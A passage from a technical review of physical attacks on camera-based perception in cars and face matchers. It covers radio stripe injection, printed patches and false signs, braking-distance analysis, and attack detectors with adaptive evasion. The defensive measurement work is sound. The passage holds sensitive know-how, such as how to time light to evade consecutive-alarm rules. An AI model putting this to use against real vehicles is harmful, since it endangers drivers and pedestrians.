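### Results on object and face detectors

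Jiang and colleagues produced stripes in the images from all eight CMOS cameras they tested. Five were sealed consumer products, including dashboard cameras and a phone. The attack's maximum range was 1.5 to 8.2 centimetres, depending on the camera. A directional antenna extended it to just over 30 centimetres in a test with one camera module.

To measure the effect on object detectors, the researchers showed 100 road photographs on a monitor to three of the cameras and injected one stripe at varying positions. The attacks were untargeted, and they didn't use the detectors' parameters. An attack succeeded if at least one detected object disappeared, appeared or changed its label. The table gives averages over the three cameras.

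| Detector | Any of the three | Hiding | Creation | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLO v4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLO v5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

These are captured results, but an attack counts as equally successful whether the detector loses one distant car or every object in the picture, and road photographs often show many objects. Detectors can also give slightly different results for two clean pictures of the same scene, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The hiding rates are therefore good evidence that stripes disturb detectors, but they don't show how likely an attacker is to hide a particular car.

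The attack changed the number of faces found in 80.4% of attempts on one face detector and 76.3% on another. Its stripes hid faces in 63.4% of attempts on average and created false ones in 15.0%.

The researchers also attached a small transmitter, switched on by remote control, to the back of a car's dashboard camera. They show examples of all three kinds of attack but don't report a success rate. This version isn't a remote attack, because someone has to get into the car beforehand to attach the transmitter.

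### Emulated and captured interference

For targeted attacks, Jiang and colleagues emulated the interference with a program that removes rows from a raw picture and then repeats the camera's colour processing. They used Bayesian optimisation, as in *Poltergeist*, to search for stripes that would cause a chosen error, then reproduced those stripes with the transmitter. In three published examples, Faster R-CNN made the same error on the emulated and the captured picture. The errors were missing a truck, reporting a person who wasn't there and labelling a traffic light as a stop sign.

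Three examples show that the method can work but are too few to show how often it does. The colours sometimes differed because the real camera kept changing its exposure and sensitivity, and Jiang and colleagues found that the detector reacted to such differences. An attacker would also need exact timing, the camera's current picture and enough time to calculate the stripes.

Bouzidi and colleagues, whose work on blur and trackers appeared in the section on sound, used no transmitter. Their program blends coloured stripes into finished video frames and uses the tracker's gradients to choose each stripe's starting position and width. As they describe it, the rest of the frame stays in place, whereas rows lost to real interference shift everything below them. The experiment tests how ideal stripes would affect a tracker, but the stripes a transmitter can produce may be quite different.

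Fitzsimmons and Czajka also compared emulated stripes with real ones and found that the emulated stripes were more uniform across the picture. They used emulation only to narrow down which signals to try, and measured success on captured frames. None of these three studies reports success rates for both the emulated and real versions of the same attack, so how much the rates differ remains unknown.

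### One signal against seven face matchers

Fitzsimmons and Czajka attacked the CMOS front camera of an unopened Samsung phone. A wire loop around the camera, 0 to 3 centimetres from the phone, produced faint vertical lines that moved across the picture. The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, for eight seconds each with the interference and eight without.

They ran seven *face matchers* on the frames. A face matcher turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two pictures as the same person if their lists are similar enough. The table shows how often each matcher wrongly rejected two pictures of the same person when the threshold was set to accept 0.1% of pairs of different people.

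| Face matcher | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The 100% rate in the paper's introduction applies only to DINOv3, a general image model not trained specifically for faces. The result for VeriLook, a commercial product, is more relevant to deployed systems. VeriLook failed in every frame for 11 of the 50 people and in none for the others. The small increases for the first three matchers are weak evidence because the results under attack varied widely. At a threshold that accepts two different people as a match 1% of the time, GhostFaceNet made slightly fewer errors with the interference than without it.

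The paper's measure of attack success hides this because it counts every person whose error rate rose, however slightly. The measure is between 52% and 58% for the first three matchers, but random variation alone could raise the error rate for about half of the people.

The experiment is still important for evaluation because Fitzsimmons and Czajka used the same signal against every matcher, with no knowledge of the models. The difference between 0% and 100% must therefore come from the matchers, whereas a high success rate for an attack tuned to each model may reflect the tuning. The results also show what an attacker can achieve without access to the model, though tuning might achieve more. The attack was "unoptimised" only in a limited sense, because the researchers had tried many signals on the camera and kept one that visibly distorted the picture.

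The rates are hard to apply to a locked phone for two reasons. The 0.1% threshold was based on 1,225 pairs of different people, so one or two pairs determined it. More importantly, the researchers compared frames from the same clip, whereas a phone compares a new picture with one stored earlier, normally taken without interference. Comparing an attacked frame with a clean one might produce more errors, including for the two matchers that made none in this test.

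Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend matchers trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the lists of numbers representing different people's faces further apart. Both unaffected matchers were trained with it, but so was GhostFaceNet, which made errors. The researchers attribute those errors to GhostFaceNet's small size. That is possible, but the matchers also differ in other ways.

### When interference raises precision

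*Precision* is the share of reported objects that are real. Fitzsimmons and Czajka write that interference raised the precision of some models in an experiment in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). They think this probably happened because nobody had optimised the attack.

An attack can succeed even if the detector's precision rises. Suppose a scene contains 100 objects and a detector reports 80 of them, plus 20 that aren't there. Its precision and recall are both 80%. If interference hides the less distinct objects, the detector might report 45 real objects and 5 false ones. Its precision rises to 90%, although it now misses 55 of the 100 objects.

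Precision can therefore reveal a creation attack, which adds false reports, but it can make a successful hiding attack look like an improvement. This is a serious weakness when evaluating radio interference, which hid objects more often than it created them in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Recall measures hiding directly. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so a fall in F1 doesn't show whether the system missed real objects or reported false ones.

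### Shielding, differential signalling and error checks

The short range of these attacks gives cameras some protection. In Ren and colleagues' formula, the power an attacker needs grows with the square of the distance, so an attack from 7 metres would take 10,000 times as much power as one from 7 centimetres. The field usually weakens faster than that close to an antenna, so the real factor is probably larger.

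A metal shield around the cable and circuits weakens the waves before they reach the signal. Jiang and colleagues consider it the most effective first step, but the shielding in the products they tested was not enough. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual electromagnetic compatibility standards address accidental interference, not deliberate attacks. A shield also needs an opening for the lens. Köhler and colleagues note that a fine metal mesh over the sensor would spoil the picture and still let some interference through. Shielding can also trap heat, which increases noise in CCDs. None of these researchers compared attack success rates for the same camera with and without a better shield.

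Differential signalling also reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. It works best when both wires pick up the same voltage, which is hard to guarantee when the transmitter is very close and one wire is nearer to it than the other.

Error checks could protect images better if processors handled errors differently. Jiang and colleagues urge manufacturers to follow the error-handling advice of the industry group behind the most common camera connection. If a processor kept a lost row's place and filled it from nearby rows with the same colour filters, the rows below would keep their correct colours. A single lost row would then be hard to notice, and an attacker would have to destroy many rows to hide an object. The researchers did not test this repair.

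Checks on the data link cannot detect interference that enters while the signal is still analogue, because the sensor converts the false brightness into numbers, calculates a correct check code for them and sends them without error. This happens in CCD cameras, and Zhang and colleagues report in *Rainbow Artifacts* that interference can also enter the analogue part of CMOS sensors without triggering digital checks.

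## Tests on production vehicles and success over a whole approach

Most of the success rates so far are based on individual frames or pictures. A car that drives past a sign records many frames of it, and its software combines them into one result, such as a speed limit on the display or a stop. The largest test of this combined result on production cars used printed patches rather than light, sound or radio waves.

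### Printed patches on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the sign recognition of four production vehicle models with printed hiding attacks that earlier researchers had developed against research models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack and car (6.67%) worked, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks report an average success rate of 51.6%.

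The two averages measure different things, which may explain part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that earlier papers on such attacks usually report the share of frames in which a detector misses the sign. A test on a commercial car, however, shows only the finished product's output.

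Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three runs. With only three runs, an attack that works on half of all drives has a one in eight chance of succeeding every time and the same chance of failing every time. The low overall success rate is therefore better supported than the result for any single combination.

The cars also moved at only 5 miles per hour. At that speed a car takes 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 30 miles per hour, so its recognition system has six times as many frames in which to detect the sign. A hiding attack that failed in this test might do better at ordinary speed.

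The 6.67% can't be applied to the attacks in the previous sections. A printed patch relies on details that mislead a particular network, and these may have no effect on the unknown network in a commercial car. A projected pattern calculated for one network has the same problem, and must also survive losses in the sensing channel. Strong blur or glare might transfer better because it removes information that any network needs. How a car's software treats a sign after detecting it does carry over, because that step doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the picture.

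Some researchers have tested light attacks on production cars. In the phantom tests, a Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) pointed infrared light at vehicle cameras in *I Can See the Light*. According to *The Invisible Danger*, an article by the car-security company VicOne, this can create false traffic signals, and the vulnerability affects several types of vehicle, including Teslas. Neither the Tesla phantom tests nor VicOne's account gives a success rate over repeated drives to compare with the 6.67%.

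### Spatial memorisation

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars use *spatial memorisation*. These cars store a detected sign until they have passed its position, even if the detector misses it in later frames. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may briefly block the view of a sign.

Spatial memorisation affects hiding and creation attacks in opposite ways. Suppose that a car has n separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and that the attack succeeds at each of them with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at all n moments, because one detection is enough for the car to store the sign. The probability is

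P(hiding) = pⁿ.

To create a false sign, the attack has to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails every time, so

P(creation) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, a hiding attack succeeds on about 12% of approaches and a creation attack on almost all of them. Even with p = 0.1, a creation attack succeeds on 88% of approaches. If the success rate changes during the approach, the product of the separate rates replaces pⁿ, so a short stretch where the attack fails can greatly reduce the overall success of a hiding attack that works well the rest of the way.

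In practice, the moments aren't independent. Two successive frames show nearly the same picture, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Some conditions also last for a whole drive, such as the ambient light or the height at which GhostStripe's stripes settle on the sign. The table shows how this changes the probabilities for 20 moments.

| Relation between the 20 moments | Hiding, p = 0.9 | Creation, p = 0.1 |
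|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four groups of five, with one outcome per group | 66% | 34% |
| One outcome for the whole approach | 90% | 10% |

Correlation between the results in different frames makes it easier to hide an object and harder to create a false one than if the results were independent. To calculate the success rate over an approach, a reader therefore needs to know both the average success rate per frame and whether the failures are scattered over all the drives or concentrated in a few.

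### The metrics and the re-evaluation

Wang, Xie and colleagues defined two system-level metrics that account for spatial memorisation: SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for creation attacks, which they call appearing attacks. A hiding attack succeeds under SysHA only if it keeps the sign undetected throughout the approach, while a single false detection can be enough for a creation attack to succeed under SysAA.

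They then re-evaluated three published hiding attacks, RP2, FTE and SIB. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2 and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE, but only from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. A hiding attack can thus still succeed on many approaches if its rate is high enough.

Under the formula pⁿ, these falls correspond to about 4.8 independent moments for RP2, 4.0 for FTE and 5.8 for SIB. These numbers only summarise how much the rates fell, and don't measure how often a commercial car decides whether it has seen a sign. But they suggest that treating every frame as an independent chance of detection would greatly exaggerate the effect of memorisation.

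Memorisation also can't explain all the failures on the commercial cars. The car that two attacks fooled does memorise signs, while the attacks on the only car that doesn't memorise them failed. Those attacks more likely failed because patterns made for research models didn't mislead the car's commercial model.

### A later test with false signs

If memorisation favours creation attacks, they should work better than hiding attacks on commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested a creation attack called DiffSign. They used an image generator to design posters that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but most people don't. When they showed such images to 121 people, 21% thought the images contained a real sign.

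The researchers printed the posters 60 centimetres wide and drove two cars from different manufacturers past them on a sunny afternoon. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "children crossing" sign. An observer on the back seat checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display. After each run, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory, because a sign remembered from one successful run could have appeared again in all the later ones.

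The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each scenario. Ma and colleagues don't state the number of scenarios, but 29 successes in 30 runs would give this figure. The result fits the prediction that creation is easier, but it isn't a clean test, because DiffSign also transfers between networks much better than older designs. In software tests on eight detectors, the creation version of SIB succeeded in 98.6% of cases against the detector it was made for, and in at most 20.4% against any of the other seven. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over all eight. Separating the effect of memorisation from that of transfer would require testing hiding and creation attacks of similar quality on the same cars.

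Ma and colleagues also apply the argument to their own per-frame results. At night, the detector reported a stop sign in only 47.8% of the frames they recorded. They argue that memorisation could raise the rate to 100% for the system. The formula gives 96% for five independent moments, so the argument is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect. Their drives in commercial cars took place by day and didn't include stop signs.

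Both of these tests measured sign recognition. A wrong speed limit on the display counts as a system-level success under the definition used here, but it doesn't show that the car would brake.

### Closed-loop simulation

In a *closed-loop* test, the system's output steers and brakes the car, which changes what the camera records next. Wang, Luo and colleagues built such a test in a driving simulator for patches that hide stop signs. They filmed printed signs at the roadside from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then used these rates in the simulation. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames in one range, the program deleted each detection in that range with 60% probability.

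The remaining detections went to a tracker, a route planner and a controller that operated the brakes. The simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line, although the highest success rate per frame was 71.2%.

The explanation lies in where the attacks fail. A car that brakes with deceleration a from speed v needs a distance of

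d = v² / (2a).

At a hard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance d is about 10 metres at 25 miles per hour, 15 at 30 and 20 at 35. To make the car run past the line, the attack has to hide the sign until the car is closer than d. The attack doesn't need to hide it after that, because the car can no longer stop in time. At 15 to 20 metres, one detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under attack, so the tracker had registered it before a car at 30 miles per hour had to brake.

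Most of this attack's apparent 71.2% success per frame was due to the short range of the detector, YOLOv2, so the contrast with zero is less striking than it looks. YOLOv2 never found even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away. The 71.2% is an average over the nine distance ranges, and the same calculation for the clean sign gives a "success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

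### Attacks designed for the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with a method they call SysAdv. It concentrates on the distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find the clean sign. Within this range, it also gives each apparent size of the sign a realistic weight. The sign's apparent width, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. If a car drives at a constant speed v towards a sign of width L, and its camera has a focal length f and takes η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of apparent width is

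η · f · L / (v · s²).

The car therefore records four times as many frames in which the sign is about 50 pixels wide as frames in which it is about 100 pixels wide. Earlier methods trained on all sizes equally often, so much of their training used large signs, which the car records only briefly, when it is already too close to stop.

With the redesigned patches, the car crossed the line in about 72% of runs on average. The attack worked better at higher speeds: against YOLOv5, violations rose from 10% of runs at 25 miles per hour to 80% at 30 and 100% at 35. A slower car can wait longer before braking, so the patch has to keep working as the sign grows larger in the image. The researchers had to adjust the patch specially to reach 10% at 25 miles per hour.

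The results also depend on the assumed brakes and tracker. At 35 miles per hour, an older patch caused no violations with hard braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo and in 50% with those of Autoware, an open-source driving system. But gentle braking from that speed takes 36 metres, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. The car might have crossed the line in some of these runs without any attack.

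The simulation behind these figures deletes detections independently of each other, but real misses tend to come in runs, which would help an attacker. It also uses a tracker with Apollo's settings, which drops an object after six consecutive misses, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second. A car with spatial memorisation would keep a sign once detected, however many frames the detector then missed, so the 72% may be far too high for such a car.

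### Collisions and unnecessary stops

Older attacks caused no violations when the target was a stop sign, but that result doesn't hold for other targets. Wang, Luo and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a printed pattern, which they added to real videos in software. The existing pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and a pattern redesigned with SysAdv did so in 82%.

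Older attacks on stop signs can also work if the car is slow. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports a simulation in which a car at 10 miles per hour never stopped, although the attack hid the sign in only 67.4% of frames over the last 30 metres. The rate was 78.8% over the last 20 metres and 100% over the attack's best 50 consecutive frames. An average over the whole approach would have underestimated the attack, because at this speed the last few metres decide whether the car stops, and the attack was strongest there.

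*ControlLoc* (2024) describes an attack on tracking instead of detection. A printed patch shifts the box around an object, so that the tracker wrongly registers a vehicle as moving into or out of the car's lane. In simulated drives with Apollo, this caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs, and neither happened without the attack. Making an object appear to move into the lane worked in 91.3% of runs, and making one appear to move out worked in 71.3%.

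A false sign must also be detected early enough for the car to react. In ten simulated drives per attack, DiffSign's false stop sign always made the car stop, while three versions of older attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to range. In their recordings, the detector recognised DiffSign from up to 30 metres away but an older poster from only about 15, which left the car too little time to react. In the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, n should therefore include only the moments when the car can still act on the false sign. A tracker that requires several consecutive detections before it accepts an object lowers the probability of success further.

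None of these simulations shows how a particular commercial car would behave. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* includes a partial check that compared a detector's confidence along one simulated approach with its confidence along 20 real ones, but this did not test the braking. Research on the differences between simulated and real driving has mostly focused on other topics. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 50 studies on the realism of surrounding traffic, the most common subject, followed by 26 on whether the test scenarios are valid.

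### What frame rates for light and sound imply

The same reasoning applies to attacks on the sensing channel if the car stores signs as the three commercial cars did. The results below are inferred from frame rates, not measured. The table assumes either 20 independent moments, as in the earlier example, or 5, which is close to the numbers calculated from the re-evaluated patches.

| Hiding attack | Success per frame | Over 5 moments | Over 20 moments |
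|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP against YOLOv3, indoors, 300 lux | 96.5% | 84% | 49% |
| SLAP against YOLOv3, indoors, 440 lux | 49.5% | 3% | almost 0% |
| Infrared pattern, car at 10 km/h (Zimmer and colleagues) | 79.8% | 32% | 1% |
| Infrared pattern, car at 30 km/h (Zimmer and colleagues) | 85.7% | 46% | 5% |

A hiding attack therefore needs a success rate well above 90% to be dependable, unless its failures occur together. If the infrared pattern failed throughout one drive in seven and worked perfectly on the rest, its 85.7% average would also be its success rate per approach. The published averages don't show whether the failures were concentrated in a few drives or spread across many.

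An alteration attack on a sign has to make the wrong label appear at least once, which is easy, and keep the correct label from appearing at all, or the car may store it as well. GhostStripe's targeted version prevented the correct label in at least 89.5% of frames. At that rate, the chance of preventing it every time would be about 57% over 5 moments and 11% over 20. The attack is also weaker at long distances, so the car may store the correct sign before the stripes take effect. It is unclear what a commercial car does after detecting two different labels for one sign; it might keep the first or the latest. Some cars also take speed limits from a map, which changes to the camera's picture cannot alter.

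Distance can also help the attacker. In Kühr and colleagues' indoor tests with the infrared display, one classifier labelled the stop sign correctly in most frames at 5 metres, but in none between 10 and 20 metres. They warn that recognition might come too late for the car to react. By the braking formula, a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 10 metres to stop even with hard braking, so it would cross the line if it first recognised the sign at 5 metres. However, a car that had already recognised the sign from beyond 20 metres could still have it in memory.

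The formulas don't apply to *Poltergeist*'s success rates, which are high for hiding people and cars and lower for creating them. Wang, Xie and colleagues found memorisation for signs, which don't move. A car can't store a pedestrian's position in the same way, because pedestrians move, and it would often brake unnecessarily if it kept every brief false detection. If its tracker soon drops missing objects, an attack that succeeds for a few consecutive frames could be enough to hide a pedestrian, while a false detection in a single frame probably wouldn't create an object.

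### Tests on a track

Researchers have begun to test light attacks on real vehicles, but not yet in ways that answer these questions. *TwinIR* (2026) used near-infrared lasers to interfere with the cameras of a research vehicle driving at no more than 10 km/h. The attack targeted networks that map the road from camera images. During the drives, the vehicle's computer only recorded the images and did not run these networks, so their errors could not affect the steering or braking.

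*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a laser blinded the depth camera of QCar, a small test vehicle, while the vehicle was driving itself. The experiment was meant to impair obstacle detection and braking, and to record data for an intrusion detector. This is closer to a closed-loop test, but blinding a depth camera is a different problem from making a camera produce a false picture, and results from a small test vehicle are weak evidence about the software in a production car.

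*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a track test that could be adapted to study attacks, though it was not designed for that. A full-size car controlled by Autoware drove alone on a closed track while a computer inserted virtual vehicles into the picture from its front camera. The car and the virtual vehicles reacted to each other. Over several laps the car had various virtual crashes, consistent with earlier simulations. Researchers could insert a ghost, stripes or blur into the camera's picture instead and measure where the car stops. The attack would still be emulated, so the result would be only as accurate as the channel model, but the tracking, planning and brakes would be real.

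## Detecting an attack and measuring the detector

Lens hoods, infrared-cut filters and acoustic shielding keep an attacker's signal away from the sensor. If some of it gets through, a person or a program may still detect it. In papers, a "stealthy" attack can be one that bystanders don't notice, one that leaves the recorded picture looking normal to a person, or one that software doesn't flag.

### Bystanders, viewers and software

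An attack can be stealthy in one of these senses and obvious in another. The infrared display on a stop sign looks dark to a passer-by, but the camera records a bright magenta disc. Anyone standing nearby can see a pedestrian projected onto the road, but software that searches for adversarial patterns does not detect it.

To test whether bystanders notice an attack, researchers would have to let people pass the scene without telling them what to look for, switch the attack on for only some of them, and question them all afterwards. Kühr and colleagues instead base their claim of stealth on the wavelength of their LEDs and the near-transparency of the spinning blades. They don't consider whether people would notice the motor, the mounting or the odd sight of a fan on a road sign.

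Researchers can test whether an attacked picture looks wrong by showing people attacked and clean pictures and asking what they see. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test of their printed posters with 121 people. Many papers instead report how much the attack changed the pixel values, which is only a rough substitute for asking people.

How the image looks may not matter in a car, because a driverless taxi has no driver to look at it, as Man and colleagues point out. It matters more for a surveillance camera, because a guard may be watching the screen or review the recording after a burglary.

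Software detection has the clearest test. Researchers run the detector on attacked and clean recordings and count the alarms.

### Error rates and the burden of false alarms

Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = attacked inputs that raise an alarm / all attacked inputs

false positive rate = clean inputs that raise an alarm / all clean inputs.

As with attack success, the input may be a frame, an object or a whole drive.

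Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Papers also report the *equal error rate*, which is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of attacks.

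A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose that 2% of clean frames, perhaps those with the sun in view, score higher than any attacked frame, and all other clean frames score lower. The AUC is then 0.98, but any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags that 2% of clean frames. At 30 frames a second, this produces 36 false alarms a minute.

At 30 frames a second, even a false positive rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute, or 1,080 an hour. Attacks are presumably rare, so nearly all alarms would be false. If a car is under attack for one minute in 1,000 hours of driving, a detector that flags every attacked frame raises 1,800 true alarms and about 1.08 million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 600 is real. A car that braked or handed over control at each alarm would be more dangerous than one without a detector.

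The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three would cut a 1% false positive rate to one in a million, or about one false alarm in nine hours. It would also miss more attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacked frames would flag all of any given three only 73% of the time, though a longer attack gives it more chances. A very short attack can end before there are enough frames to raise an alarm. The Mobileye device registered a projected sign shown for a tenth of a second, which is three frames, so a rule that requires five alarms would always miss it.

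A detector's errors aren't independent from frame to frame. Low sun can produce flare for minutes, and a detector that mistakes flare for an attack will raise hundreds of alarms in a row. An attacker who knows that the rule requires three consecutive alarms can evade it by switching the light off in every third frame. Requiring three alarms within any five frames prevents this but lets through several times as many false alarms.

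### Looking for traces in the picture

In the extended version of GhostImage, Man and colleagues detect an attack by checking whether a ghost overlaps a detected object. This makes sense because the sun and headlights produce ghosts all the time, and most fall on nothing important. The method also checks for consistency over space and time to remove false positives. On the experimental data, its equal error rate was 5% in the worst case. If that is a rate per frame, it means 90 false alarms a minute at 30 frames per second.

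A manufacturer can measure the ratio r for every ghost its lens produces and calculate where the ghosts of any visible lamp should fall. It can't do this calculation if the attacker's light source is outside the picture. Natural flare can also land on a real sign. If this triggers an alarm, the alarm is false because nobody is attacking, but the label may still be unreliable.

Kühr and colleagues propose an infrared detector that looks for magenta, the false colour their sensor records for infrared. It finds patches where red, green and blue are all at or near their maximum, then examines the area around each patch. If more pixels there have very high red and blue values than have very high green values, it raises an alarm. Other sensors record infrared as red or purple, so each type of sensor needs its own rule.

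Kühr and colleagues tested the rule on more than 180,000 images from their own experiments. It raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images, but at 30 frames a second that rate would produce eight an hour. It detected 98.9% of attacked images of the stop sign at night but 79.3% indoors. For the speed limit sign, it detected 78% of attacked images with the 30-centimetre display, 55% with the 20-centimetre one, 98% with the portable 15-centimetre one and 66% with the 10-centimetre one. These figures don't fit the paper's statement that detection declines with smaller displays. Something other than size must matter, perhaps how strongly each display saturated the sensor.

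The two false alarms are also weak evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms on a real road. The attack-free images show the same few scenes as the attacked ones, whereas a night drive contains many saturated lamps, some with purple fringes caused by the lens. Kühr and colleagues present the detector as a proof of concept and don't test it against an attack designed to evade it. An obvious way to try to evade it would be to dim the LEDs until no patch is saturated, but the remaining glare may be too weak to change the label.

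Nassi and colleagues' phantom detector uses four small neural networks to assess light, surroundings, surface and depth separately, and a fifth combines their results. A projected sign may have the right shape and colours but appear in an implausible place or have bricks showing through it. The detector caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, and was also tested against adversarial examples.

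As a rule of thumb, a detector that raises no alarms on n independent clean examples could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3/n. For 10,000 clean frames, that is 0.03%, or about 32 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second. A test would need millions of varied frames to show that a detector raises few enough false alarms for daily use.

### Why a search for a local patch misses a projection

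Lovisotto and colleagues tested SLAP against SentiNet, a defence that pastes the decisive part of a picture into other pictures and checks whether their labels change. SentiNet was designed to detect printed patches, which cover a small part of a picture and make a classifier give the same label to almost any picture that contains them.

A projector can change an entire sign. The region that decides the label is then the whole sign, as it is for a clean sign, and pasting either sign over another picture changes that picture's label. Attacked and clean signs therefore give similar results, and no threshold separates them well. The same problem arises with blur and with stripes across the whole frame, which have no local patch to cut out.

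Training the network on projected patterns worked better, reducing SLAP's effectiveness by up to 80% even in light that favoured the attacker. Such training makes the network harder to fool but doesn't detect attacks.

### Checking whether an object moves as its label implies

An attack detector can also examine the model's output instead of the pixels. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks an object's label against its movement. A tracker describes each object by a sequence of boxes, each with a position, a height and a width. A *recurrent neural network*, which processes the boxes one after another and keeps a running summary, then predicts the kind of object from the boxes alone. If it predicts "car" but the object detector labelled the object "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm. The check is the same whether a sticker, a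 projector or a loudspeaker caused the wrong label.

On real driving videos from BDD100K, the false positive rate was 5%. This rate is per tracked object, so a car that passes 20 objects a minute would get about one false alarm a minute. The rate was 8% on simulated videos, and 17% when Man and colleagues trained the network on simulated videos and tested it on real ones.

PercepGuard needs about five frames, which the paper converts to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But both sets of videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. A pedestrian and a car are harder to tell apart in a sixth of that time, so accuracy at 30 frames a second may be lower.

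The adaptive evaluation is the most thorough of any detector discussed here. The attacker wants a car labelled "person" and has the parameters of both the object detector and PercepGuard. A program searches for the pattern Δ that minimises

‖Δ‖ + μ_MC · L_MC + μ_ST · L_ST.

L_MC is low when the object detector outputs "person", and L_ST is low when PercepGuard's network also classifies the resulting boxes as "person". An attacker unaware of the defence leaves out L_ST. To succeed, an adaptive attacker has to change the shape or position of the boxes as well as the label, for example by making a wide box tall and narrow.

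The table shows emulated results. Patch sizes are in pixels, and each image is 416 by 416 pixels. The last column is the share of objects that got the wrong label multiplied by the share of those that PercepGuard missed.

| Attack | Speeds used by PercepGuard | Wrong label | Detected | Wrong label and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, 60 × 60 patch | none | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 20 × 20 patch | none | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
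| Adaptive, 40 × 40 patch | none | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| Adaptive, 60 × 60 patch | none | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Adaptive, light over most of the scene | none | 88.1% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| Adaptive, 60 × 60 patch | own and relative | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with false lidar data | own and relative | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, with false speed sensor data | own and relative | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
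| The same, with both false | own and relative | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |
| Adaptive, light over most of the scene | own and relative | 90.7% | 96.9% | 2.8% |

The fifth row matters most for attacks with light. A powerful projector that can alter everything except the sky can change enough of the image to shift the boxes, and PercepGuard then misses more than half of the successful attacks. (The paper prints 62.7% instead of 50.8% and 1.9% instead of 2.8%, but neither printed figure follows from its own formula.) The abstract mentions only the patches.

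Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object closes most of this gap. An object that stays ahead of a car moving at 40 miles per hour can't be a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box. Detection rose from 85.7% to 99.4%, but the added speeds may not account for all of the improvement, because the tests without them used real videos and the tests with them used simulated ones. The car's own speed evidently contributes a lot, though, because detection fell to 85.3% when the attacker also falsified the speed sensor. False lidar data did little harm, probably because the growth of the box already shows how fast an object is approaching.

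Man and colleagues also tested the attacks on the road, with a monitor on the back of a truck or a projector in the following car. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attack instances. It missed two displayed pictures of people because both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It caught every adaptive attack, but these used the 20 × 20 patches, which rarely evaded it in the software tests either. Man and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need a 120-inch monitor for the larger patches, or a projector costing about $13,000 for an attack at night from three metres.

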